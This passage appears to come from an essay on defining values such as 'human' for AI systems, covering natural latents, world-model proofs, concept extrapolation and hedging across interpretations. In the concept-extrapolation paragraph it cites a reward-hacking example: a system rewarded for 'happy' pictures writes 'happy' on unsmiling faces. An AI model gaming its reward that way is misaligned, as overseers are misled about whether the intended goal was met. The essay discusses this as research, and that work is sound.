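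In a comment on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, a reader doubts that "chair" is a natural abstraction at all. Rocking chairs, office chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, and are grouped together because each suits one sitting person. A natural latent may still exist, but the example suggests that the observables have to include people and what they do with the furniture. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises work on natural latents for relying on examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and rarely dealing with "friendship" or "goodness", which matter more for stating values.

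A further problem is how to get from a particular chair to chairs in general. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* considers a version of this problem for colour, which is what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. It proves a theorem that may help, but leaves the application for later. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced in *Condensation*, has similar aims. It splits a description of the world across many latent variables instead of using one, so it may suit a vocabulary better. The theory is still developing, and *Research directions in condensation* begins a survey of the remaining work.

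### What the shared observables contribute

The theorem is the best answer so far to the worry that two minds might divide the world into unrelated concepts. But it assumes that Alice and Bob already share observables, which connect their latents to each other and to the world. If Bob lived on Twin Earth and had only ever seen XYZ, but made the same predictions about "water" as Alice, the equations would still translate his latent into hers perfectly.

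The choice of observables also determines which concept is natural, and that concept may not be the one people value. Let X₁ be a long conversation with Ann on Monday and X₂ another on Tuesday. A natural latent over these would consist roughly of her memories and character, which an accurate emulation has too. If X₁ and X₂ are instead two samples of her blood, the latent includes her genome, which she may share with an identical twin and which a frozen sample would preserve after her death. Both latents could translate well between Alice's model and Bob's, but keeping Ann safe means more than preserving either one. Similarly, a class can be perfectly natural in Lewis's sense without being the one people care about.

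### Agreement on average

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which nearly identical predictions aren't enough. A channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that it copies its input, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is tiny for a system of this size. Yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty.

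Some readers objected that Alice and Bob hardly agree in any ordinary sense, since one of them would need overwhelming evidence to adopt the other's view. This objection seems right, though people and machines that learn from similar data may never be in Alice and Bob's situation. The post also describes a way to construct latents that are less sensitive to such differences, but the guarantee weakens as the number of observables grows.

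Rare cases are a more ordinary danger, because the theorem bounds the average error. Suppose Alice's and Bob's concepts of "human" match except in one case in a million, where knowing Bob's verdict doesn't help us predict Alice's. This adds at most a millionth of a bit to the average uncertainty, but in a population of eight billion it affects 8,000 individuals. A bound of 0.12 bits, like the one for the coin, would allow complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question in 12% of cases. An engineer could reasonably ignore a small average error in a temperature, but the disputed cases of "human" are rare, and a mistake about one of them could kill someone.

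Communities can also have different versions of a concept without making different predictions. Two doctors may agree about everything that will happen to an embryo and disagree about whether it is a human. They may even share a natural latent for its stage of development but draw the line at different stages. The theorem guarantees that they can translate the stages, but not that they will draw the line in the same place. A comment on *A Test Suite for Concepts* makes a related point about "honesty", whose definition partly contains a judgement that the behaviour is good. Many people approve of ambushes in war and hesitate to call them dishonest.

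### Proofs about a world model

Some researchers hope to state safety requirements in a formal model of the world and then prove that a system meets them. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) reports on Safeguarded AI, a research programme that has drawn in category theorists and aims to build a "gatekeeper" AI system by combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Topos Institute's *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (2023) argues that such a model can be useful even if it is too large to solve, because scientists can compare simpler approximations with it or derive guarantees about behaviour from it.

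Category theory suits this work because it describes how to build large models from small ones while keeping track of the assumptions. But a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model matches it. Suppose engineers prove that a robot arm never comes within a metre of anything labelled "human" in its model. If the vision system labels a person under a blanket as furniture, the arm can hit her even though the theorem is true. The engineers therefore also need to test the cameras on people to see how the label works in practice.

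Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has built a category for studying changes of model. Its objects are models made of features and probabilities, and its morphisms are relations between the possible worlds of one model and those of another. Armstrong acknowledges that features don't fit well into the categorical formalism and that transitions between models are not so easy to understand. The poor fit of features is a serious drawback for stating values, because we would use features such as "has a pulse" to tell Ann from her emulation.

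Category theorists and safety researchers also tend to want different things from such work. Hirsh reports in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that safety researchers at the 2021 meeting often asked how to define something like the good, and someone else, usually a category theorist, would start analyzing the concept instead of answering. Both reactions are understandable, since a machine needs a usable definition before it acts, but a precise definition of the wrong concept may be worse than none.

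### Pointing, hedging and asking

If nobody can define "human" for every case, we could point to the people alive today and have the machine extend the concept from there. This connects the word to actual people, which the olog didn't do. *Concept Extrapolation* describes the skill the machine would need, which is safely extending a concept from a narrow situation to a wider one. The paper's extreme case is defining human beings in terms of quantum fields.

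Armstrong explains the difficulty in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them, and it gets a reward for the happy pictures. Once it can change the text, it writes "happy" on unsmiling faces. The expression and the text had always gone together, so the examples couldn't determine which one the reward was for. Pointing at the people alive today leaves us with the same problem, because none of them has a human mind without a living body, so we can't tell from them whether the mind alone would be enough. We can add examples that have one feature without the other, but only the ones we think of.

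A machine could also hedge by keeping several translations and giving each a probability. Suppose it gives 0.6 to "human" meaning living people and 0.4 to it meaning emulations. Its whole budget could protect either a million living people or a billion emulations. If it maximises the expected number of humans it protects, it spends everything on emulations, because 0.4 × 1,000,000,000 is far more than 0.6 × 1,000,000. Emulations would win because they are cheap to run, even though the machine considers that translation less likely.

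Taking logarithms prevents this. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to living people. Apart from constants, the machine then maximises

0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x),

which is largest at x = 0.6, however cheap emulations are. It never abandons either group, but if only living people count, it wastes two-fifths of its budget. It also gives nothing to an interpretation that isn't on its list.

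Finally, the machine could leave hard cases for people to judge later. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) supports a process like this. It argues that concepts are good or bad only relative to goals, but goals depend on the concepts we already have, so we have to revise both as we go. People have always handled new cases this way, and it suits open texture better than a definition does. But the people judging will rely on what the machine tells them, and Wentworth's pictures of possible worlds show how a genocide could go unnoticed.

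"Let humans decide" also depends on the disputed word "human", since a billion emulations could outvote everyone else if they count as humans. Whoever writes the instruction can avoid this by naming a specific court or parliament whose members are alive now. Until that body rules on the woman whose brain the doctors scanned, the machine can keep her emulation intact and do nothing that would be hard to reverse.
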